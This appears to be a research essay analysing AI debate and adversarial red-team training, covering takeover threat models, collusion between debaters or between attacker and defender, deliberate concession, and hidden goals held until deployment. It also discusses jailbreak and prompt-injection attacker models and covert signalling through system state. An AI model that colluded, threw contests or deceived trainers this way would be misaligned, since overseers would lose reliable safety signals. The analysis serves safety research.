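Hubinger's requirement addresses debaters that care about what happens after the verdict. In *The “AI Debate” Debate*, Michael Cohen worries that a debater could win by tricking the operator into running a program that takes over the world, replaces the operator and declares that debater the winner. Per-episode myopia doesn't prevent this, because the takeover is a way to win the current debate.

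Whether a debater would try to take over depends on how far ahead it plans within the debate. Cohen imagines a single chatbot that prints one word at a time and reads whatever the operator types back. If it optimizes only for the operator's next reply, he is fairly sure it will never construct a catastrophically dangerous argument. If it optimizes for a long enough series of replies, he thinks it would very likely take over to control them.

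Cohen agrees that a chatbot with a horizon of one word is also useless. He suggests starting with a short horizon and lengthening it until the system just becomes useful, which he calls the tiptoe approach. This approach might fail if the system becomes dangerous before it becomes useful. The two thresholds could also differ by topic, so a horizon that is safe for questions about vacations might not be safe for other questions. He singles out debates about how to stop people from deploying dangerous AI as particularly risky.

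A commenter objects that a horizon of one reply can still cover a long time. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance the researchers will go on holiday for a month before they type anything. The system might then spend a little effort preparing for that month, as long as this barely worsens its results in the usual case. Cohen answers that his chatbot can only print a word, so it cannot prepare. His answer works for a system limited to one word, but the commenter had in mind one that could write any amount between replies, which is closer to a debater giving a speech.

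Cohen expects one of the debaters to trick the operator eventually, even though they never cooperate and their rewards stay opposed throughout. He grants that a rival may make the trick harder, since Bob has good reason to warn the operator if Alice's program would make her the winner. But both debaters would be pushing the operator in dangerous directions. He compares them to two equally good basketball players shooting at the same hoop from opposite sides, whose balls may collide above it many times before someone scores. If each attempt had a 99% chance of being blocked, for instance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed with probability 63%.

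Cohen's remedy is the sealed room described earlier, which means people don't have to find a safe length. But it works only if the debaters don't care what happens after the verdict, which Hubinger says debate also requires. This indifference may be harder to get with longer debates, if Carlsmith is right that long episodes encourage longer-term goals.

Cohen argued that if debate poses no existential risk, people can try it and adjust the rules until judges get good answers. Christiano objected that researchers are currently comparing approaches, so they need to know both whether a method is safe and whether it works. He also doubted that debate could be safe without being competitive, meaning that its honest answers are about as good as what a malicious system could produce. People need those answers to supervise the next system. If the answers are much worse, people will have to supervise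 something far smarter than themselves without help.

He added that if your own AI could easily kill you to win a debate, someone else's AI would probably already have killed you for your money. Cohen doubted this because he thought one or two leading projects might have systems that nobody else could match for months or more, and could use that time to control them carefully. He also pointed out that an overseer only has to keep up with the system it oversees, not with every rival project. Christiano answered that this would mean holding that system back, and he didn't see how to keep such an arrangement stable.

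Cohen's lead time might make a cautious trial possible, but it doesn't answer Christiano's main point. If debates have to be so short that the answers are poor, they won't help anyone supervise a stronger system. But Cohen is right that having an opponent isn't enough to make longer debates safe.

### Paying debaters to concede

Abram Demski questions whether debates should be zero-sum. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), he proposes that the judge score each turn instead of the whole debate. A player who seems to defeat the previous argument gets 1 point, and the player whose argument was defeated loses 2. A player who concedes or says something unconvincing gets 0.

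In Demski's example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill. One AI recommends a kitten. The second AI objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and recommends donuts for the office instead. The first AI answers that a friend could take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. The second AI concedes. If the judge finds both rebuttals convincing, each AI ends with a score of 1 − 2 = −1.

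The larger penalty is there to make conceding better than lying. Suppose a player has nothing honest left to say, and the opponent is sure to expose any lie if the debate continues. If the debate has probability p of ending first, a lie earns

1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average. This is less than the 0 for conceding whenever p is below one half. If an exposed lie cost only 1 point, lying would earn 1 − (1 − p) = p, so a player would always rather lie and hope for the last word.

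This scoring gives the players a shared interest in avoiding rebuttals. Suppose every argument, good or bad, has a rebuttal that convinces the judge. If each player makes five rebuttals, each ends with 5 − 10 = −5, but if neither makes any, both end with 0. Demski compares this case to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He also discusses Kovařík's warning that debaters can end up leaving flaws unmentioned when their rewards are not fully opposed.

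In the comments, someone who had worked on a recent set of debate rules raised the standard objection that debaters may collude if their rewards aren't zero-sum. Someone replied that this fear treats the training process too much like a person. If trainers use a myopic method on a prisoner's dilemma, the incentives favour defection, so the agents learn to defect. The person replying acknowledged that trainers would have to avoid some methods that don't work this way, and that a network could collude if it developed goals and plans of its own.

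Krueger and colleagues' experiments, with and without population-based training, support both the reply and its first exception. The second exception is more serious for debate, because Hubinger's argument and the collusion argument are both about agents that already have plans of their own.

Demski's scoring could produce silence even without such plans. He suggests training each statement on the judge's reaction to it and to the next one. Suppose Bob can point out a real flaw, but Alice always has a false rebuttal that convinces the judge. If the debate is sure to continue, speaking up earns Bob 1 − 2 = −1 and conceding earns 0, so training teaches him to concede, even if Alice promises him nothing and he has no interest in later debates. A trainer would also find this hard to spot if, as Demski expects, honest players concede early too. Demski later added a note to the essay admitting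 that he hadn't given much of an argument for preferring scores that aren't zero-sum.

### Looking for a better move

Beth Barnes, a researcher who has worked on debate, told Filan (2021) that a single debate gives you no particular reason to trust its answer. The idea is that rewarding models for winning gives them the right training signal. But a model learns from that signal only if it tries the better move often enough, and a debater that mentions a flaw once in a million debates will hardly learn to mention it.

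A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A 2025 sketch of a safety case for debate tries to address the problem with *exploration guarantees*, which would be evidence that the debaters could not find much better strategies by exploring further. A reader objected that debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, much as prisoners forced to fight each other might cooperate to escape. A researcher who worked on the sketch shared the worry, but answered that a debater who deliberately ignores a flaw could get a higher reward in that debate by pointing it out. Showing that further exploration wouldn't raise the debater's reward much would therefore be some evidence that it isn't colluding.

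With the usual scores of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a debater loses 2 points by throwing a debate it could have won. If a trainer could show that no other strategy would raise the debater's average reward against its current opponent by more than 0.02, the debater could be throwing at most one debate in a hundred. This limit would hold even if the opponent threw debates in return, because the debater would still gain 2 points by winning each debate it now throws. The trainer also wouldn't need to know how far ahead the debater looks or what it wants.

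This would be useful, but one debate in a hundred could still include the few that matter most, such as those about whether to give an AI system more control. A guarantee about training also doesn't cover a debater that changes its behaviour after deployment, which is Hubinger's main concern. No one has such a guarantee yet. The researcher said the sketch was only a gesture at ways to get one, and that they didn't yet know whether any would work.

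The sketch contains little about collusion between a debater and an AI judge. The researcher thought exploration guarantees might help with this too. A judge could also be much less capable than the debaters, perhaps too weak to manipulate its own training by avoiding certain moves.

### Debate training in 2026

In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, an episode is a single debate about a problem similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge votes on whether Alice's final answer is correct. In some runs, Alice can rebut Bob's critique before the vote. Bob's prompt contains his instructions, the question and the debate so far, with no notes from earlier debates. Alice and Bob share weights, and anything they carry from one debate to another has to be in those weights.

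The training method also keeps the debates separate. For each problem, the trainers pick one turn at random and hold the earlier turns fixed. They sample several versions of that turn, play each through to a verdict, and update the model only on those versions. When the turn is Bob's, they compare critiques of the same solution. A critique that omits a fatal flaw is therefore compared with any that mention it, and a favour from another debate can't offset a lower reward. The learning algorithm is proprietary, though, so outsiders can't check every detail of the update.

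The judge's votes give the two players opposed rewards, but their full rewards don't always have a constant sum. A player that fails to set out its private reasoning in the required format gets −1 instead of its share of the votes. Critiques and rebuttals also lose reward in proportion to how far they exceed a word limit. Suppose a player that goes over the limit loses 0.1 in reward but gains an extra 0.15 of the votes. In a debate with a rebuttal, both players would have reason to go over. If both did, the extra votes would cancel and each would be 0.1 worse off than if neither had, so two far-sighted players could gain by agreeing to stay within the limit. The trainers would welcome that agreement, but other penalties could give players reason to make agreements the trainers don't want.

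The evidence for debate's small gain in peak accuracy comes from only a few runs. Kenton and colleagues compared three runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one that rewarded Alice for matching the known answer. That single run peaked at about 77.3% accuracy, and debate closed about 45% of the gap between the runs without a critic and that peak. They calculate a 99.87% chance that debate has a higher peak than training without a critic, but warn that this figure overstates the certainty because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

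Without a critic, Alice learned to insert remarks posing as the judge or as Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob present, Alice didn't develop these habits, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

The reward strongly shaped Bob's behaviour. One version of his prompt told him to be an honest broker and confirm Alice's solution if it was correct. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did, and he objected to ambiguities in the wording when he had no better objection. He behaved the same way when his prompt told him to make the strongest case against her. This supports Demski's complaint that a zero-sum score gives a critic no reason to concede to a correct answer. However, preliminary runs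 that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

A critic that always attacks can also mislead the judge. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and others, who trained debaters on an easier set of mathematics problems. Alice's counterpart became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In the DeepMind experiments, weakening the judge led to similar behaviour, with Bob inventing quotations from Alice's solutions.

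None of the experiments that Kenton and colleagues describe tests whether debaters spare each other across debates. The closest is a run with the weakened judge in which prompts told Alice to give a wrong answer and Bob to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion, which meant defending Alice when she was wrong. At first Bob often missed blatant errors or conceded to bad mathematics. As training went on, Alice went back to solving the problems, and her accuracy peaked at roughly the level it reached with ordinary prompts. Bob kept inventing errors, and the judge did worse than it had with an ordinary Bob.

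Ordinary rewards can undo an instruction to let wrong answers through, but there is no sign that the players tried to protect the arrangement from training. The researchers call the test relatively mild.

Their measurements offer a little indirect evidence about collusion. If Bob had often kept quiet about Alice's mistakes, the judge would have accepted more wrong answers, so its verdicts would have matched the known answers less well. With the ordinary judge and prompts, the verdicts kept matching for much longer with Bob than without him. This check could easily miss occasional silence. It also works only because the mathematics problems have known answers, which a debate about pension plans would not have.

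## Red team against blue team in safety training

Red-team training, like debate, scores two models against each other. An attacking model (the red team) writes requests meant to make a defending model (the blue team) do something harmful, and the defender learns from the attacks that work. If the attacker knew of a weakness and never used it, the defender wouldn't learn to fix it, and the trainers could release the defender without knowing about the weakness.

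### One model attacks and answers

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. Each game starts from a seed prompt, such as a request for a program that deletes government files. The attacker rewrites the seed as a stealthier request with the same intent. The defender sees only the rewritten request and replies to it. The model reasons privately in each role before it writes.

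Other seeds are harmless, such as a request for a program that reads public government files. The attacker must then make the request look suspicious without making it harmful. If every request were harmful, the defender could win by refusing everything.

A classifier decides whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains r_harm for a harmless reply and loses r_harm for a harmful one. It also gains r_refusal for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses r_refusal for answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. The attacker gets the negative of the defender's total. For example, if r_harm is 2 and r_refusal is 1, a harmless reply that refuses a harmful request gives the defender 3 and the attacker −3.

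| Request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +3 | −3 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −3 | +3 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +3 | −3 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −1 | +1 |

Each role also gets a small reward for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format, and the attacker gets another if rewriting the seed request doesn't change whether it is harmful. Neither reward reduces what the other role gets.

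Liu and colleagues trained five models and evaluated them on 14 benchmarks. Attack success fell by up to 95% in models that already had safety training, but the largest cuts came on bluntly worded requests that those models already handled well. On the blunt requests in one benchmark, for example, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful replies fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Averaged over all the measures of how models handled harmful requests, the improvement was 33% to 45%, depending on the model. Attacks spread over several turns still succeeded for 80% of the harmful behaviours tested on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, down from 88%.

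Training against a changing attacker did help. A larger Qwen model originally gave harmful replies to 74.2% of the disguised requests in the WildJailbreak benchmark. Training on a fixed set of attacks reduced this to 50.5%, and self-play reduced it to 37.2%. The self-play attacks were also 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender.

### The always-refusing defender

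A theorem about a simplified game motivates the design. In this game, a harmful reply earns the defender −1 and a safe reply earns at least 0. A bare refusal earns exactly 0, because it is safe but unhelpful. According to the theorem, at a Nash equilibrium the reward model rates the defender's reply to every possible prompt as safe.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at an equilibrium the defender replied harmfully to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. At an equilibrium the attacker must do at least that well, so the defender would average −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would do better by switching, and the two strategies wouldn't be an equilibrium.

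The same argument works with the rewards used in training only if refusing always earns the defender more than replying harmfully. This requires r_harm to be larger than r_refusal. If both were 1, a harmful answer to a harmless request would earn −1 + 1 = 0 and refusing that request would earn 1 − 1 = 0, so the defender would have no reason to prefer refusing.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the format and faithfulness rewards aren't part of the zero-sum payoff. They treat these rewards as limits on the strategies the players may use and argue that the theorem applies unchanged to the game with those limits. Because they can't enforce strict limits on a neural network, they use penalties instead, and heavier penalties bring the game closer to the one in the theorem.

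One of these limits forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, which rules out the always-refusing defender that the proof depends on. The appendix doesn't address this problem. The proof can be repaired if some permitted defender refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one safely. But that assumes the model can always tell the two apart, a much stronger assumption than that it can refuse. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, as the appendix states.

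### Room for cooperation

Liu and colleagues don't report any collusion between attacker and defender. We can still compare the two players' rewards with the conditions that give opponents a shared interest, but this is an analysis of incentives, not an experimental finding.

The two roles have little chance to make a deal within a game, because each game is one attack and one reply, and it ends before either role can return a favour. The next game starts from another seed, without a transcript of the last one. Before each update, the trainer subtracts the role's average reward in the current batch from its reward in each game. This shifts every game's score by the same amount and never credits a concession in one game with a win in another.

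The format reward is harmless too. It isn't zero-sum, but each role can earn it without the other's help by following the format.

The faithfulness reward could support a bargain. In a hypothetical case, the attacker gets 0.5 for a faithful rewrite and −0.5 for an unfaithful one, while the opposed part of its reward averages −1 for faithful attacks and +0.5 for unfaithful ones. The attacker then prefers to be unfaithful, because it averages 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 rather than −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the defender averages −0.5.

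Both would do better if the attacker stayed faithful and the defender deliberately let through enough attacks to bring the opposed part to 0. The attacker would then average 0.5 and the defender 0. In a single game the defender would break this deal, since it does better by resisting a faithful attack, but both roles might keep it if reward from later games also counted. The attacker does seem to have an incentive to be unfaithful, since the faithful share of its rewrites fell to about 60% when Liu and colleagues trained it against a fixed defender.

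Training also penalises each role for moving away from the original model. Two far-sighted roles could both reduce this penalty by attacking and defending with less effort, like the debaters who agreed not to try hard.

Because the roles share weights, the trainer has to treat their rewards separately when updating the model. Suppose that in one batch the defender averages +2 and the attacker −2. A defender that refuses a harmless request gets +1, which is above the combined average of 0 but below the defender's own average. Comparing it with the combined average would reinforce the refusal. Liu and colleagues therefore compare each reward only with others from the same role, which they found critical for learning from opposite rewards.

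This separates the updates, but a model that came to care about its combined reward as attacker and defender would respond only to the format and faithfulness rewards and the penalty for change. It would write well-formatted, faithful attacks but have no incentive to make them work.

### Attackers that stop attacking

Some attackers in these experiments stopped attacking, or stopped using most of the attacks available to them, but neither result looks like an attempt to help the defender.

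The attacker that faced a fixed defender kept winning, but nearly always in the same way. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 of its attacks into 35 known tactics. In 86.3% of them, the attacker wrapped the harmful request in a detailed story. This is *mode collapse*, in which a model settles on one kind of output that earns a good reward. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. The researchers also calculated an effective number of tactics, which would be 4 for an attacker that used four tactics equally often. It was 1.9 with the fixed defender and 4.6 with self-play. A fixed defender never learns to block the tactic the attacker uses most, so training does little to push the attacker towards others.

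Outright refusals had a different cause. With Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker refused to write 25.3% of the attacks sampled during training, compared with about 0.1% or less for three Qwen models. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's stronger general tendency to refuse requests, which can carry over to the attacker because the attacker and defender share weights. When they started from a version of Llama with its refusal behaviour removed, the attacker refused 7.2% of the time.

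One of their examples makes deliberate restraint even less likely. A Llama attacker refused to reword a harmless question about the rise of the Khmer Rouge, on the grounds that it couldn't give a historically inaccurate response. This looks more like a misplaced habit of refusing, since the refusal doesn't protect the defender from anything.

Weak exploration can't fully explain these refusals either. An attacker that writes three attacks for every refusal has plenty of chances to learn that attacking earns more reward. But training also rewards the same weights for refusing harmful requests as the defender, so it may keep reinforcing refusal even as the attacker's rewards weaken it.

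*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) first trains the attacker alone against a frozen defender to overcome its "alignment-induced refusal", then trains the two together. Weak exploration is a greater danger when the attacker starts out refusing almost every time, just as the debater almost never mentioned a flaw.

A deliberately restrained attacker would be able to use an attack that works but would withhold it to serve another goal. To test for this, a trainer could pit a copy of the attacker against an unfamiliar defender and see whether it resumes attacks that the original no longer uses. The trainer would then replay those attacks against the usual defender. If they worked, the original had been giving up reward by not using them, whereas if they failed, it had good reason to drop them. Giving up reward still wouldn't prove intent, because an attacker that had stopped exploring would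 do the same. An attack that returns at once was probably available all along, so the speed of its return would help to distinguish restraint from a lack of exploration.

### Swapping the rewards instead of reversing them

Some designers have deliberately given up zero-sum scoring. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that it makes the attacker's task too easy. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. The defender then learns little about real attacks.

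Their method, AdvGame, gives the attacker a definite goal for each kind of seed. When the seed is harmful, the attacker's goal is to make the defender comply, and the defender's is to steer the user towards safe information. When the seed is harmless, the attacker's goal is to make the defender steer away from the request, and the defender's is to comply. Gibberish meets neither model's goal. The attacker and defender are separate models, partly because Paulus and colleagues worried that shared weights would lead the attacker to refuse.

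The attacker and defender share an interest in avoiding gibberish, which the trainers welcome. The scoring might also give them a shared interest that the trainers don't want. One standard measures compliance and another measures how well the defender steers away from the harmful request, but a higher score on one doesn't have to mean a lower score on the other. A reply that opened with a careful warning and then gave the harmful instructions might do fairly well on both. Paulus and colleagues don't report such replies, and a good judge would mark them down.

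The updates give the attacker and defender little opportunity to trade favours between games. The trainer compares two attacks written from the same seed, and two replies to the same attack, so what happened with another seed doesn't affect the comparison. The attacker's score also depends only on the better of the defender's two replies. If the defender deliberately gave bad replies 10% of the time, at random, both replies to an attack would be bad only 1% of the time. Scoring the better reply wouldn't stop a defender that always gave bad replies to a particular kind of attack.

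The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three sets of prompts. Each of the last four rows shows results for AdvGame with one part changed.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| With an attacker that never improves | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
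| With a judge that scores replies singly | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Without averaging the model's recent weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| With numerical rewards and a different update rule | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |

AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam here, but the comparison doesn't show that opposed rewards caused the difference, because no row changes only the scoring. Even the version in the last row, which is the closest to Self-RedTeam, uses separate models as well as swapped rewards. Without the averaged weights, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three sets.

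The run with an attacker that never improves gives a rough idea of how much a passive opponent would weaken safety training. Attack success on WildJailbreak nearly doubled, from 8.5% to 16.6%, but stayed far below the original 69.6%. An attacker that improved at everything except exploiting one serious weakness could do more harm than this average suggests.

AdvGame also has drawbacks. With Llama, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, close to Self-RedTeam's 72.8%.

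### Paying an adviser for improvement

In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) drop the attacker from training. Their method, WaltzRL, trains one model to answer users and another to give it feedback. The feedback model labels a draft as unsafe, an unnecessary refusal, or fine, and suggests changes if it isn't fine. Both models stay in use after training. The researchers object that ordinary safety filters block a whole response when only part of it is risky, which makes unnecessary refusals more common.

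With WaltzRL, unsafe replies to WildJailbreak prompts fell from 39.0% to 4.6%, and unnecessary refusals on another benchmark fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. These figures aren't directly comparable with AdvGame's, because WaltzRL uses two models for each reply.

The answering model gets a reward of 1 for a reply that is safe and not an unnecessary refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model's main reward is the difference its advice makes to that score. It gets this reward only if it labelled the draft correctly, because without this condition its labels became less accurate during training.

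Because the feedback model is rewarded for improvement, it benefits when the first draft is bad. If the first draft is good, the answering model gets 1 and the feedback model gets nothing for improvement. If the answering model instead writes an unsafe draft on purpose and corrects it after receiving advice, the draft gets 0, the revision gets 1, and the feedback model gets 1 for the improvement. Leaving aside the smaller rewards, the pair then gets 2 points instead of 1.

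Zhang and colleagues describe their overall aim as maximising the two models' rewards summed over all rounds, which would favour this trick. Their updates don't favour it, because when the trainer uses a first draft for an update, it counts only that draft's own score. A bad draft earns 0 where a good one would earn 1. This myopic, per-step signal removes an incentive that the overall objective contains.

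### Many opponents and frozen opponents

A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train an attacker to write these instructions and an agent to resist them. Liu and colleagues describe the method as population-based training. That term can refer to a pool of opponents or to a procedure that copies the most successful models, and the two affect cooperation differently.

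Training a defender against a pool of opponents should make deals harder. The pool could include earlier versions of the attacker, which are no longer learning and so gain nothing from a favour. These versions may also use tactics that the current attacker has dropped, which limits the damage from mode collapse.

Copying the winners adds an outer loop to training, which may give the models a reason to look beyond the current game. Suppose a trainer ranks attackers against attackers and defenders against defenders, then copies the top half of each group. An attacker that has already secured its place loses nothing by deliberately losing its remaining games, like the debaters that needed only one win. The defender it loses to moves up the ranking, and the trainer may copy that defender in the belief that it is robust.

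OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) presents an attacker that learned alongside a varied collection of defending models, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI then used it in training GPT-5.6 Sol, the same article says. OpenAI reports that this model failed one-sixth as often on a test of direct prompt injections as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier. The two models presumably differ in other ways, so the attacker may not account for all of the improvement.

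Training the two sides in turns may create another gap. *Learning to Attack and Defend* freezes the defender while it updates the attacker. If a trainer then freezes the attacker while the defender learns, each game still has a winner and a loser, but only one side's reward affects each update.

If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, two evenly matched models that always try to win each average 0 in the games used to train them. If each deliberately loses the games that train only the other, both average +1. Losing those games doesn't affect a model's own training, so neither has to trust the other to repay a loss. As a result, the defender would practise against weak attacks. To cooperate this way, the models would have to recognise whose turn it was to learn and already have a habit of acting on it, because a frozen model can't learn a new one. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame remove the opportunity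 by updating both sides on the same games.

### Short horizons and fresh starts

Hubinger's claim that reinforcement learning in general needs per-episode myopia would also apply to red-team training. A defender that cared about what happened after training could refuse every harmful request until its trainers deployed it. An attacker could expose this only by convincing the defender that deployment had already begun.

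The Self-RedTeam theorem doesn't limit how far ahead the players look, and its proof covers only a single game. Carmona and Carvalho's result suggests that repeating the game wouldn't change much if both players wanted only the part of the reward on which they're opposed and neither had a lasting secret. Myopia would add protection if either condition failed. For example, if an attacker and a defender wanted the same thing after deployment, the attacker would have a reason not to expose the defender's hidden goal, just as a debater might protect a copy of itself.

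Clearing the agents' memory is a more modest precaution, and *RvB* (2026) comes close to it. Its red and blue agents take turns attacking and repairing a computer system, and they start each round with no memory of the last. The method doesn't train the agents, and the reset is part of that design, not a stated defence against collusion. The system keeps its changes between rounds, so the red agent can infer from them what the blue agent has done. An agent could also send a message through the state of the system, perhaps by leaving a particular setting unrepaired.

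When agents learn, clearing their notes doesn't change their weights. Paulus and colleagues describe a method by other researchers that goes further and retrains the defender from scratch in each of two rounds. This would erase any habit of cooperating the defender had learned in the contest, but not a goal the model had before the contest, because every new defender would start with it.
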